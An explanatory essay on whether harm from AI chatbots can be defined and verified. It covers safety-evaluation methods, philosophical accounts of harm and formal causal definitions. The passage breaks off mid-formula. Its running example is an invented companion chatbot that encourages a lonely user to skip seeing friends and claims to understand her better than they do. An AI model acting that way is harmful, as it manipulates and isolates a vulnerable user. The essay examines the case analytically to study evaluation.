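# Whether harm from AI systems can be defined and verified when harm is partly subjective

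## How AI systems are tested for harm

Companies that build chatbots test them for harm, usually before release and often again afterwards. Testers give a set of prompts to the large language model behind the chatbot (a program trained on text to produce text) and have people or other models score the replies against a written policy. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), these scores shape procurement guidelines and the documents that accompany a model's release.

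Nearly everyone agrees that some outcomes are harmful, such as a death from a poison that a chatbot explained how to make. Harm is harder to test for when it depends partly on how the affected person feels, what she wants, and what the evaluator thinks a good life contains.

In an invented case, Joan is 34, lonely, and new in her job. In the evenings she starts talking to a companion chatbot, an app designed for emotionally engaging conversation. One Friday she writes that she is tired and might skip dinner with two friends. The chatbot encourages her to stay in and adds that it understands her better than they do. Similar exchanges follow for three months. By the end, Joan sees her friends about once a month instead of every week, and she takes her troubles to the chatbot first. When her sister asks how she is, Joan says she is happier than she has been in years.

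Two people could read every message between a user and a chatbot, agree on all the facts, and still disagree about whether the chatbot harmed the user. Such a case is plausible. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of companion users, called "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness but also score higher on problematic use. The wider evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that link heavy use of AI companions to more loneliness and less human contact, others in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and one that found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

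### The steps of an evaluation

Microsoft's *Measure potential harms*, a guide for developers, gives three steps: prepare prompts likely to elicit each harm, submit them and collect the output, then sort the output by strict criteria fixed in advance. The guide advises doing this by hand on a small set first and automating it later. In practice, each step involves several decisions. Most of the examples below come from work on "emotional reliance" at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, because that work is the nearest real counterpart to Joan's case.

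Testers first choose harm categories, the named classes of harm they will look for. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the emotional reliance category includes signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships". OpenAI announced there that it would add this category to its standard safety tests for future models, alongside its older measures for suicide and self-harm. Until a category exists, a reply like the one Joan received that Friday can go through testing without anyone looking for what is wrong with it.

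The choice of prompts can change a test's result considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety document for a voice model, reports results on two sets of prompts. The first set uses real recordings from users who agreed to share them, selected around cases that older voice models handled badly. For the second, OpenAI generated text from its safety policies, aimed at difficult edge cases, and converted it into speech. On emotional reliance, where 1 is a perfect score, the new model scored 0.82 with the real prompts and 0.91 with the synthetic ones, while its predecessor scored 0.88 and 0.72. The new model looks slightly worse than the old one on the real prompts, though the difference is not statistically significant, and much better on the synthetic ones.

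The testers then run the prompts and record the responses. They have to decide whether to test the model alone or with the safeguards that surround it in the product. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff ran the main safety tests on the model alone. Testers also have to decide how long a conversation to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule, and found that 68% rely on single exchanges. Testing a single exchange would catch the Friday reply but miss the three months.

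After that, either a person, called a rater, or a language model, called an AI judge, labels each response. Both work from a policy that sets out what counts as harmful output. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that the wording of these policies often leaves room for interpretation. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting such language to teach about it breaks the rule. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes AI judges that check whether a response contains anything the relevant policy disallows. OpenAI has also published an example of a good answer to a user who says they prefer talking to AI over real people. In it, the chatbot thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what people give and cannot replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.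 The Friday reply does nearly the opposite, and a rater would probably mark it as a violation, even without knowing what happened to Joan afterwards.

Finally the testers combine the labels. Where several raters have labelled the same response, the usual practice is to take the majority view. The result is then a simple proportion:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{number of responses labelled harmful}}{\text{number of responses tested}}$$

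Many developers report the share of responses that pass a test rather than the share that fail. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated tests scored an updated GPT-5 at 97% compliant, against 50% for the previous version, so violations fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%. For the same update, OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% in recent real traffic, and clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 42% fewer undesired answers. These figures are compatible because the prompts, the judges and in one case the comparison model were different. Readers need to know which prompts and judges produced each figure to interpret it. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard test sets do not represent average use.

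### Hazard, risk, harmful output and harm

People often run four terms together when they talk about these results.

| Term | Meaning | In Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm | A chatbot with a tendency to discourage users from seeing other people |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | How probable it is that users like Joan end up worse off, and how much worse |
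| Harmful output | A response judged likely to cause or contribute to harm, whether or not harm follows | The Friday reply |
| Harm | An adverse effect on someone's well-being (how well her life goes for her) or interests | Joan's life going worse for her, if it does |

The definitions of hazard and risk come from safety engineering, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives them in almost the same words, but usage varies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental OECD, uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm and "AI incident" for one that did. It counts psychological harm as harm to health, so Joan's three months could qualify as an incident if she was harmed, which is disputed. Some published lists of harms also include hazards. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) points to a Microsoft taxonomy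 that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A missing fail-safe is a hazard, because nobody is worse off until something goes wrong.

Most evaluations measure harmful output. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 79% of the benchmarks use a proportion of yes-or-no outcomes, such as harmful or harmless, as their main or only measure. This proportion describes how a model responded to a chosen set of prompts. Estimating risk also requires knowing at least how often users send such prompts and how bad the consequences are.

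Yu and colleagues illustrate the first of these gaps with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. They multiplied the share it did not refuse in each category by how common such requests are in a large collection of real conversations. They estimated that about 1 in 100,000 queries would be a self-harm request that the model did not refuse, compared with 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity, even though the refusal rates were similar.

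Measuring exposure still does not show whether anyone was harmed. The same researchers built a trial benchmark for teenagers' mental-health conversations, with weights for severity and estimates of how many teenagers use each product. It goes further than most benchmarks, but they state that the result does not estimate how many people were harmed. Microsoft's guide is less careful. It describes the goal as quantifying "the harms produced by your solution", yet all three of its steps deal with prompts and outputs.

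Testing outputs is useful because it can happen before anyone uses the product, and because developers can change a model's replies far more easily than they can track what happens in users' lives. But to find out about harm itself, researchers have to study people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 participants that measured feelings of loneliness separately from actual isolation from other people. Someone might not feel lonely despite having little contact with others.

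### Reliability, validity and verification

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If three raters label the Friday reply today and again next month, and the labels match, the labelling is reliable to that extent.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct, the thing it is supposed to measure, such as emotional reliance. A test can be reliable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its target. *CompanionBench* (2026), which presents a test for companion chatbots, argues that a single score for warmth or empathy mixes tone with substance, and so rewards the flattery that a good companion should resist. If every rater always agreed that the Friday reply was warm, the scores would be perfectly reliable but close to useless for measuring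 whether the reply was good for Joan. When *CompanionBench* scored substance separately, models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive.

Verification means showing, with evidence others can check, that a particular case meets a stated definition of harm. Validity, by contrast, is a property of a test. Suppose harm is crudely defined so that a chatbot harms a user if it causes her to lose at least half her contact with friends. Her calendar and messages could establish the drop. Establishing that the chatbot caused it would be harder, because a new job, for example, can also leave less time for friends. A sceptic could still examine the evidence on both points and accept the finding, even while thinking the definition a poor one.

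### Where judgement enters

That last possibility matters because anyone evaluating Joan's chatbot has to make judgements at several points, starting with how to define harm. If harm means feeling worse, her own report is strong evidence that the chatbot didn't harm her, but if losing friendships is bad for a person however she feels about it, the same facts suggest that it did.

Deciding whether Joan was harmed also requires a baseline, a state to compare with her actual one. She may be better off than she was in her first lonely weeks in the job, but she may be worse off than she would be now if the chatbot had encouraged her to go to dinner. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right.

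The result also depends on which category an evaluator uses and how it is worded. An evaluator could file Joan's exchange with the chatbot under emotional reliance, under manipulation, or under no category. OpenAI's description of emotional reliance refers to attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being "or" obligations, so Joan's lost evenings with friends are enough to raise concern. If the description used "and" instead, the chatbot could pass because Joan reported being happy.

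Someone also has to set a severity threshold, the point at which a bad effect is bad enough to count. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and separates the measurable side of risk from the subjective judgement of what is acceptable, and to whom. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. Thresholds can also depend on who the user is. The GPT-6 Astra document describes stricter limits on emotional reliance for users under 18, so a reply that passes for Joan might fail for a 15-year-old girl.

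A test can avoid disputes about where the threshold for harm lies by using only cases far beyond it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for unhealthy attachment to chatbots, uses deliberately extreme conversations in which the user becomes almost totally dependent on the chatbot. It argues that encouraging this dependency is wrong whichever side one takes in the debate about AI companions. That seems right, but the agreement depends on leaving out less extreme cases like Joan, who still has a job and sees her friends once a month.

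Raters applying the same policy still disagree about individual replies. When clinicians scored responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. How much this disagreement matters depends partly on how testers combine the labels. Suppose three raters label each of 100 replies, and exactly one rater objects to each of 30 replies, while nobody objects to the other 70. The violation rate is 0% by majority vote, 30% if a single objection is enough, and 10% if the testers average all 300 labels. Choosing between these methods means deciding how much a minority's objection should count.

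Anyone who wants to test Joan's chatbot for harm therefore has to answer two questions. Can they define harm well enough to test for it? If Joan's sister says the chatbot harmed her, can someone who does not share her values check whether that is true?

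## What it means to harm someone

Most philosophers who write about harm start from the idea that harming someone means making her life go worse. To apply this idea to a particular case, an evaluator needs a baseline to compare the person's life against and a view of what makes one life better than another. Accounts of harm deal mainly with the baseline and leave the question of what makes a life better to theories of well-being.

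Most of these accounts are also about overall harm. A vaccination hurts, so it harms a child in one respect (philosophers call this pro tanto harm), but it benefits her overall if it keeps her from a serious illness.

### Four test cases

Philosophers test an account of harm by comparing what it implies about particular cases with the judgments people make before they have any theory. Johansson and Risberg use these four cases, among many others, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*.

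In Tear Gas, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. In No Golf Clubs, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Otherwise, Robin would have had the clubs and been better off. In Slightly Worse Golf Clubs, Batman gives Robin a very good set instead of the superb set he also owns and would otherwise have given him. In Hampered Recovery, a boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother, who wants him to stay ill, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse than he was just before taking the drug, but he would have recovered fully without it.

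The numbers below are invented. They stand for how well the affected person's life goes.

| Case | Before the act | After it | If the act had not occurred | If the agent had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear Gas | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| No Golf Clubs | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Slightly Worse Golf Clubs | 10 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| Hampered Recovery | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Most people would say that the Joker harms Batman, that the mother harms her son, and that Batman does not harm Robin by giving him very good golf clubs. Philosophers disagree about the case called No Golf Clubs, and Johansson and Risberg think it may be best to suspend judgement.

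### What each account implies

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), a study of what the criminal law may forbid, defines harm as a setback to interests. A person has an interest in something when she has a stake in how it fares, such as her health or friendships. For legal purposes, Feinberg added that the setback must be wrongful, so a shopkeeper who fairly wins a rival's customers does not harm the rival in this sense. A setback must be measured against some baseline, and Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, lists Feinberg among those who use what would otherwise have happened.

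That measure on its own gives the counterfactual comparative account, which has more supporters than any other. An event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Philosophers usually spell this out with possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. The relevant one is the nearest, which lacks the event but otherwise differs as little as possible from what happened:

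$$e \text{ harms } S \iff W_S(\text{nearest world without } e) > W_S(\text{actual world})$$

Here $W_S$ is the well-being of the person $S$ over her whole life. The account gives the right result in Hampered Recovery, since 9 is more than 4. But in Tear Gas, Batman would have been at 2 and is at 5, so on this account the Joker does not harm him and even benefits him. In Slightly Worse Golf Clubs, Robin would have been at 15 and is at 14, so Batman's present harms him. If we add Feinberg's wrongfulness condition, Batman would no longer count as harming Robin in the legal sense. The Joker still would not count as harming Batman, because Batman has suffered no setback on the counterfactual measure.

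Tear Gas is an example of preemption, where one bad event prevents another that would have happened instead. In a less contrived example, a chatbot gives a poisoner a recipe that he would otherwise have copied from a library book. On the counterfactual account, the chatbot's reply does not harm the victim.

On causal accounts, an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state. The accounts differ over what "bad" means. If it means bad in itself, as pain is, the account matches common opinion on the four cases but fails on a painless killing, because being dead is not bad in itself. If it means worse than before, the account fails on Hampered Recovery, where the boy is at 4 before and after. A third version counts a state as bad if the person would have been better off not being in it. On this version the Joker harms Batman, who would be better off with gas in neither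 eye. But Robin would also be better off if he did not own merely very good golf clubs, so Batman's present again counts as harm.

The comparison with an earlier time still has defenders. *What it means for an event to harm* argues for a causal account with a historical baseline. Unruh thinks that critics confuse suffering harm with doing it. In a case much like Hampered Recovery, Unruh argues that the patient already suffers harm because he is worse off than before he fell ill, and that the drug prolongs this harm. Someone born with a painful condition has never been better off, so Unruh holds that a person suffers harm if she is badly off or if her well-being is lower than it was. This account identifies who suffers harm but not who harmed them, and an evaluator of chatbots needs to know both.

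Seana Shiffrin's definition, quoted in *Harm as negative prudential value*, says that harm involves "a significant chasm or conflict between one's will and one's experience", or between one's will and one's wider life or circumstances. It requires no comparison with another time or another possible world. Gas in the eye counts as harm under this definition, but a good present does not. The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that people can rationally will their own harm, and that the definition implies only rational creatures can be harmed. The second objection applies to the boy in Hampered Recovery if he is very young. The account also has trouble with people who lose something and remain well off. Shiffrin criticizes comparative accounts for counting a billionaire's loss of a thousand dollars as harm. Unruh replies with the example of a brilliant professor who takes a drug and loses a few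 IQ points. She is still very intelligent, but it seems wrong to deny that she has been harmed.

Johansson and Risberg propose a simpler definition, on which an event harms someone if it adversely affects her well-being. They do not define "adversely affect" because they think people already understand it well enough from other contexts. A stock market crash can adversely affect an economy even if an equally damaging event would otherwise have happened. In the same way, the Joker adversely affects Batman no matter what the Joker would otherwise have done.

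| Account | Tear Gas | No Golf Clubs | Slightly Worse Golf Clubs | Hampered Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common opinion | Harm | Disputed | No harm | Harm |
| Counterfactual | No harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Causal, state bad in itself | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Causal, worse than before | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Causal, better off without the state | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
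| Shiffrin | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm, if the boy can will rationally |
| Johansson and Risberg | Harm | Unclear | No harm | Harm |

Johansson and Risberg's account fits common opinion best, but partly because it leaves so much to the reader. Someone unsure whether Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs will be just as unsure whether he adversely affected Robin's well-being. Johansson and Risberg concede that their account is less informative than its rivals, but they count this shared uncertainty in its favour, since a definition of an unclear concept should be unclear in the same places. That is reasonable if the aim is to analyse the concept, but it does not help someone who has to check a claim of harm, because Joan and her sister could both accept the definition and still disagree.

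### Repairs to the counterfactual account

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts that Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs instead of giving them to him, at least in Bradley's original version, where the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. The Joker harms Robin by preventing a benefit, but he does this only by changing Batman's mind, and that change of mind affects Robin in exactly the same way. So if one of them harms Robin, both do, though the harm is small. Anyone who finds even this implausible can set a minimum size for harm, or deny that golf clubs affect Robin's well-being.

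Klocksiem tries to avoid that result in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem suggests that Archie was probably never going to hand it over, so even in the nearest possible world where he does not change his mind, Jughead has no hat. Hanna answers that this depends on Archie's reasons. If Archie is selfish, Klocksiem may be right. But if a fashion critic's mockery put Archie off, the nearest world may be one where he ignores the critic and gives Jughead the hat. Klocksiem (2022) still grants that Batman does not harm Robin by withholding the clubs.

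Hanna and Klocksiem both respond to preemption cases by distinguishing overall harm from harm in one respect. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. They say the heart attack harms him in one respect but not overall, since he was about to die anyway. This is fairly plausible for the heart attack but much less so in Alastair Norcross's case, where Bobby Knight, a basketball coach with a famous temper, chokes a philosopher but would have dismembered him had he not been taking anger-management classes. On the counterfactual account, the choking benefits the philosopher overall, which implies that an assault can be beneficial because the attacker was prone to a worse one.

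Hanna therefore gives free acts a separate rule, which compares what happened with the nearest possible world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type. The agent's most basic intention determines the type. Knight's basic intention is to hurt the philosopher, so the comparison is with a world in which Knight does not try to hurt him. Under the same rule, the Joker's act would also count as harm. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, objects that the rule brings blame into the definition of harm, and offers a version of the case without an attacker. In it, a philosopher trips over a book and permanently damages her windpipe, which happens to save her from a runaway lawnmower. Her windpipe is as damaged as if Knight had choked her, yet Hanna's rule for free acts does not apply. The rule would also be awkward to apply to Joan's chatbot, because someone would first have to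 decide whether a chatbot has intentions or whether its developer's intentions should stand in for them.

Neil Feit's defence relies on plural harm, the idea that several events can together harm someone even if none does so alone. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same instant and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but the two together do. This seems right for the gunmen but helps less with Knight, because on Hanna's reading Feit's account still implies that the choking benefits the philosopher. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg also reject Feit's use of plural harm to answer a different objection, that on the counterfactual account an act that harms someone can leave her much better off than one that benefits her. For example, Batman harms himself if he chooses a very good outcome over a slightly better one, and benefits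 himself if he chooses a terrible outcome over a worse one.

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme traces these problems to a choice about which act to evaluate. The Joker sprayed one eye, but he also sprayed Batman, who would have been fine if the Joker had not sprayed him at all. Thieme divides the available outcomes into those closer to the best one and those closer to the worst, then finds the pair of acts that determines which group the outcome falls into. An act harms someone if it is a way of performing the worse act of the pair.

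In Slightly Worse Golf Clubs, Robin can end up at 15, 14 or 10. The 14 is grouped with the 15, so giving him the very good set benefits him. In Tear Gas, the outcomes are 10, 5 and 2, and the 5 is grouped with the 2, so the Joker harms Batman. Keeping the clubs in No Golf Clubs still counts as harm. Thieme measures closeness by how similarly the person fares in several respects, not by totals alone, and admits that the dividing line is vague. The approach may also fail if the alternative is bad enough. If the Joker would otherwise have tortured Batman for a year, being sprayed in one eye looks much closer to being left alone than to being tortured, and the Joker again seems to benefit Batman. A later paper, *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (Thieme, 2025), argues that no version of the counterfactual account solves the problem.

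### Doubts about the notion itself

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Bradley draws the more drastic conclusion that moral theorists should stop using the notion of harm. He lists seven conditions that an account of harm should meet, including that it fit the cases, explain what all harms have in common, and stay neutral between theories of well-being. He finds no account that meets them and calls the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble". He also suspects that moral judgement distorts verdicts about harm, because people more readily call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds five of the seven conditions unobjectionable. Folland (2025), in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, notes that others share Bradley's doubts.

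Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing accounts does not show that harm is a jumble. Some of those accounts fail because they classify too many events as harm, and adding more ways for an event to qualify would only make this worse. If moral disapproval distorts people's verdicts about harm, anyone seeking a definition can set those verdicts aside. Johansson and Risberg also offer a unified account of their own. They argue that harm can be a single concept even though people can affect someone's well-being in many ways, just as murder is a single concept even though there are many ways to murder someone.

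This answers Bradley's argument about the concept but gives evaluators little guidance. Johansson and Risberg suspect that no single factor makes an event an adverse influence on someone. Sometimes it is partly what the event causes, and sometimes it is partly what would have happened without it. An evaluator would still have to work out which applies. Bradley's suspicion about moral judgement also matters in practice, particularly if harm is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. A rater who disapproves of companion chatbots may be quicker to see harm in the Friday reply.

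In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross argues that an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and that the conversation helps to determine which alternative is appropriate. On this view, no act harms anyone in itself. Suppose Norcross's father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. People discussing his plans for the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, and people discussing how he treated his father can truly say that it benefited him. Similarly, Joan's sister and the company could both be speaking truly, because her sister may have in mind a chatbot that would have encouraged Joan to go to dinner, while the company may have in mind Joan alone without any chatbot.

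In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) argues that Norcross's account misdescribes how people use the word "harm". If Norcross were right, a speaker could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called that act harmful, and my claim was true, but the act was not harmful." Competent speakers know that "I" and "here" change their reference with the speaker and the place, and Eggleston finds it implausible that they have all failed to notice "harm" changing in a similar way. Johansson and Risberg add that a mosquito bite remains harmful even in a conversation about deaths, whereas "tall" depends on the comparison, since a man who is tall among his colleagues may not be tall among basketball players.

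Eggleston prefers a fixed comparison with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. The results for inactivity, in the last column of the table of numbers, are good. The Joker harms Batman, the mother harms her son, and Batman does not harm Robin in either golf case. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* also defends a revised counterfactual account as a solution to preemption.

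Norcross had already described a hard case for this baseline. A stranger can press any of 100 buttons. Button 0 spares a victim all pain, button 99 causes almost the maximum pain, and pressing no button causes the maximum. She presses button 99. Compared with doing nothing, this benefits the victim, a conclusion Norcross thinks is plainly false. Eggleston accepts that she benefits the victim and says that only a monster would choose that button. Another problem with the baseline is that doing nothing can never count as harm, even for someone who watches a child drown.

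Testing depends less on who is right about the word "harm", because Joan's sister can say what she is comparing Joan's life with. If the baseline is the chatbot not replying at all, the question is whether Joan would have gone to dinner that Friday and been better off for it. Formal definitions that use causal models or a default level of utility also have to choose a baseline.

### What makes a life go worse

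After naming her alternative, the sister still has to show that Joan is worse off than she would have been under it. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of well-being. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

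The standard case for separating these theories is an undiscovered betrayal. A woman's husband has an affair for years. She never finds out, he treats her as kindly as ever, and she dies content. If the affair made no difference to her experience, a hedonist has to say that it did not harm her. A desire theorist will usually say that it did, because she wanted a faithful husband and did not have one. An objective-list theorist will agree that it harmed her if the list includes honest relationships or knowing the truth about one's own life. Some philosophers reach the hedonist's conclusion for a different reason. They hold that something can harm a person only by changing something in her or by preventing a good change in her.

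*Harm as negative prudential value* gives a milder example of unfelt harm. A committed vegan enjoys a meal without learning that it contains animal products. The paper, which defines harm by what is bad from the person's own perspective, concludes that the meal harms her even though it gives her pleasure. If that is right, someone who notices no harm may still have been harmed.

Joan's case differs from the betrayal because she knows the facts of her own life and likes it. A hedonist will give weight to her report that she is happier, though she is comparing herself only with her past self. She might have been happier still with her friends, or she might become lonely in a year. These are difficult empirical questions, but people with different values could agree on how to investigate them.

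For a desire theorist, whether Joan is harmed depends on what she wants, which may have changed. She may have wanted close friends in her first lonely weeks and may now prefer her evenings with the chatbot. If the chatbot helped change her preference, it is unclear which desire should count. Some desire theorists count only what a person would want if she were well informed, so they would ask what Joan would want after rereading three months of messages. For an objective-list theorist, the missed evenings with friends are probably a loss in one respect, whatever Joan says. Whether she is harmed overall depends on how much friendship matters compared with the comfort she gets from the chatbot.

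Bradley considers the counterfactual account's compatibility with all these theories a strength. De Villiers-Botha argues that this neutrality is illusory, because assumptions about well-being already shape people's verdicts. If Robin has clinical depression, his psychiatrist has recommended golf, and he cannot afford clubs, it seems much more plausible than in the original example that Batman harms him by keeping a set that Batman himself does not need. Robin would have been better off with the clubs in both versions, but he needs them more in this one.

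The counterfactual account works with any theory of well-being, but it is not neutral in use. Anyone applying it to Joan's case has to choose a theory, and the three theories lead to different judgments. A defender could reply, with some justification, that the account already allows for this because a larger loss is a larger harm, but the user still has to choose a theory. De Villiers-Botha would also prefer a neutral definition, because disputes about well-being are so hard to resolve, but doubts that one is possible.

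### Cases that every account classes as harm

In many cases, the different accounts of harm agree. De Villiers-Botha gives the example of Robin, who is hit by a bus and maimed. Suppose that he was healthy and would have stayed healthy, that the injury is painful and lasting, that he did not want it, and that he gets nothing in return. He is then worse off than he was before and worse off than he would have been, and his condition conflicts with his will. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all agree that the collision reduced his well-being. The same holds for someone who survives a painful poisoning with lasting injuries, if nothing equally bad would otherwise have happened to her.

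The accounts disagree when these features are missing. If a second bus was about to hit Robin anyway, the simple counterfactual account does not count the first collision as overall harm. If he was already just as badly injured, the comparison with his earlier state shows no loss. If the injury causes no pain or other intrinsically bad state, the causal account that requires such a state does not count it as harm. If he chose the injury, as a patient chooses surgery, Shiffrin's account may not apply. Joan's case resembles the last two, because she is not in pain and, as far as anyone can tell, has the evenings she wants.

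## Formal definitions of harm and the baseline they need

Some computer scientists have defined harm precisely enough to calculate with, partly for legal reasons. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) note that the proposal for the EU's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that stakeholders had asked for a definition. They also argue that automated systems need a formal definition because such systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them.

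### Causal models

These definitions use causal models, which describe a situation with variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, such as whether a stationary car is blocking the road. Each of the others has an equation that calculates its value from the variables that directly influence it. To work out what would have happened if a driver had braked, the modeller replaces the equation for braking with "yes" and recalculates everything that depends on it. This calculation serves the same purpose as the philosophers' nearest possible world, but its accuracy depends on the equations.

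Under the simplest test of causation, an event causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the event. That test fails in preemption cases, such as when a heart attack kills Batman just before a cannonball would have. Halpern's definition of causation therefore lets the modeller hold some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

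### Harm below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add three things to a causal model: a variable for the person's outcome, a utility $u$ that scores each outcome from 0 to 1, and a default utility $d$, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. Their definition is contrastive, meaning that it concerns whether one action *rather than another* caused one outcome *rather than another*. An action $x$ with outcome $o$ harms a person if there is an alternative action $x'$ and an alternative outcome $o'$ such that:

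- **H1:** the actual outcome is worse than the default, so $u(o) < d$.
- **H2:** doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$.

The causal claim in H2 has three conditions of its own. First, both $x$ and $o$ must have happened. Second, switching from $x$ to $x'$ must produce $o'$ while some set of other variables (possibly none) is held at their actual values. Third, $x$ must contain nothing superfluous. For example, if someone presses two buttons and only one is wired to anything, the cause is pressing that one.

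There is also a stronger notion, strict harm, which adds a further condition:

- **H3:** the actual outcome is no better than what would really have followed from $x'$, with nothing held fixed.

The default separates harm from a failure to benefit. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, it is reasonable to make receiving a tip the default, so the customer harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so there is no harm, even though the causal structure and the utilities can be identical to those in the American case. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They consider this flexibility an advantage because reasonable people can disagree about what the default should be.

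### The fence and the stationary car

In their main example, Bob is riding in a self-driving car when it detects a stationary car ahead. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, but the cars will collide in 8. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely.

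Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. To check H2, we compare steering into the fence with doing nothing, while holding fixed that Bob's car never hit the stationary car. Under that assumption, Bob would have been uninjured if his car had not steered into the fence. Steering into it therefore caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, so H2 holds, and whether Bob was harmed depends on H1.

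| Default utility | A reason for choosing it | Is 0.5 below the default? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passengers are entitled to arrive uninjured | Yes | Harm |
| 0 | With 8 seconds left, a collision was the normal expectation | No | No harm |

The verdict is harm if the default is above 0.5, and no harm otherwise. The road, the car and Bob's injuries are the same in both rows.

Even with a default of 1, this is not strict harm, because doing nothing would really have led to the collision and a utility of 0. The manufacturer can therefore admit that its policy harmed Bob and still argue that the policy was justified. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. If we add "alert the driver" to the model as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the alternative outcome is 1 and the car strictly harmed him.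 It is a factual question whether Bob could have managed the manoeuvre, but facts are less likely to settle whether the model should include an option that the manufacturer designed out of the car, because that depends partly on what the manufacturer owed him.

The tumour case is similar. A hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and she dies. Her family and the hospital agree that she would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. Let death have a utility of 0 and survival after surgery 0.8. The family sets the default at 0.8, the outcome she could have expected with a human reader, and concludes that the system harmed her. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Under that policy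 she dies, so the default is 0 and there is no harm. This argument works only if the default is this patient's own outcome. If the default were the average outcome for patients whose scans the system reads, which is presumably well above 0, she would count as harmed.

The same inputs determine how much harm there was. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure the harm relative to an alternative outcome as

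$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\bigr)$$

and take the largest value over all the alternatives that meet the causal condition. Bob's harm is 0.5 with a default of 1 and 0.3 with a default of 0.8. Adding up harm across people requires further value judgements. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would object much more if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if chance had picked them.

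### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual comparative account and use a default action in place of a default utility. If an agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm compared with the default action $\bar a$ is

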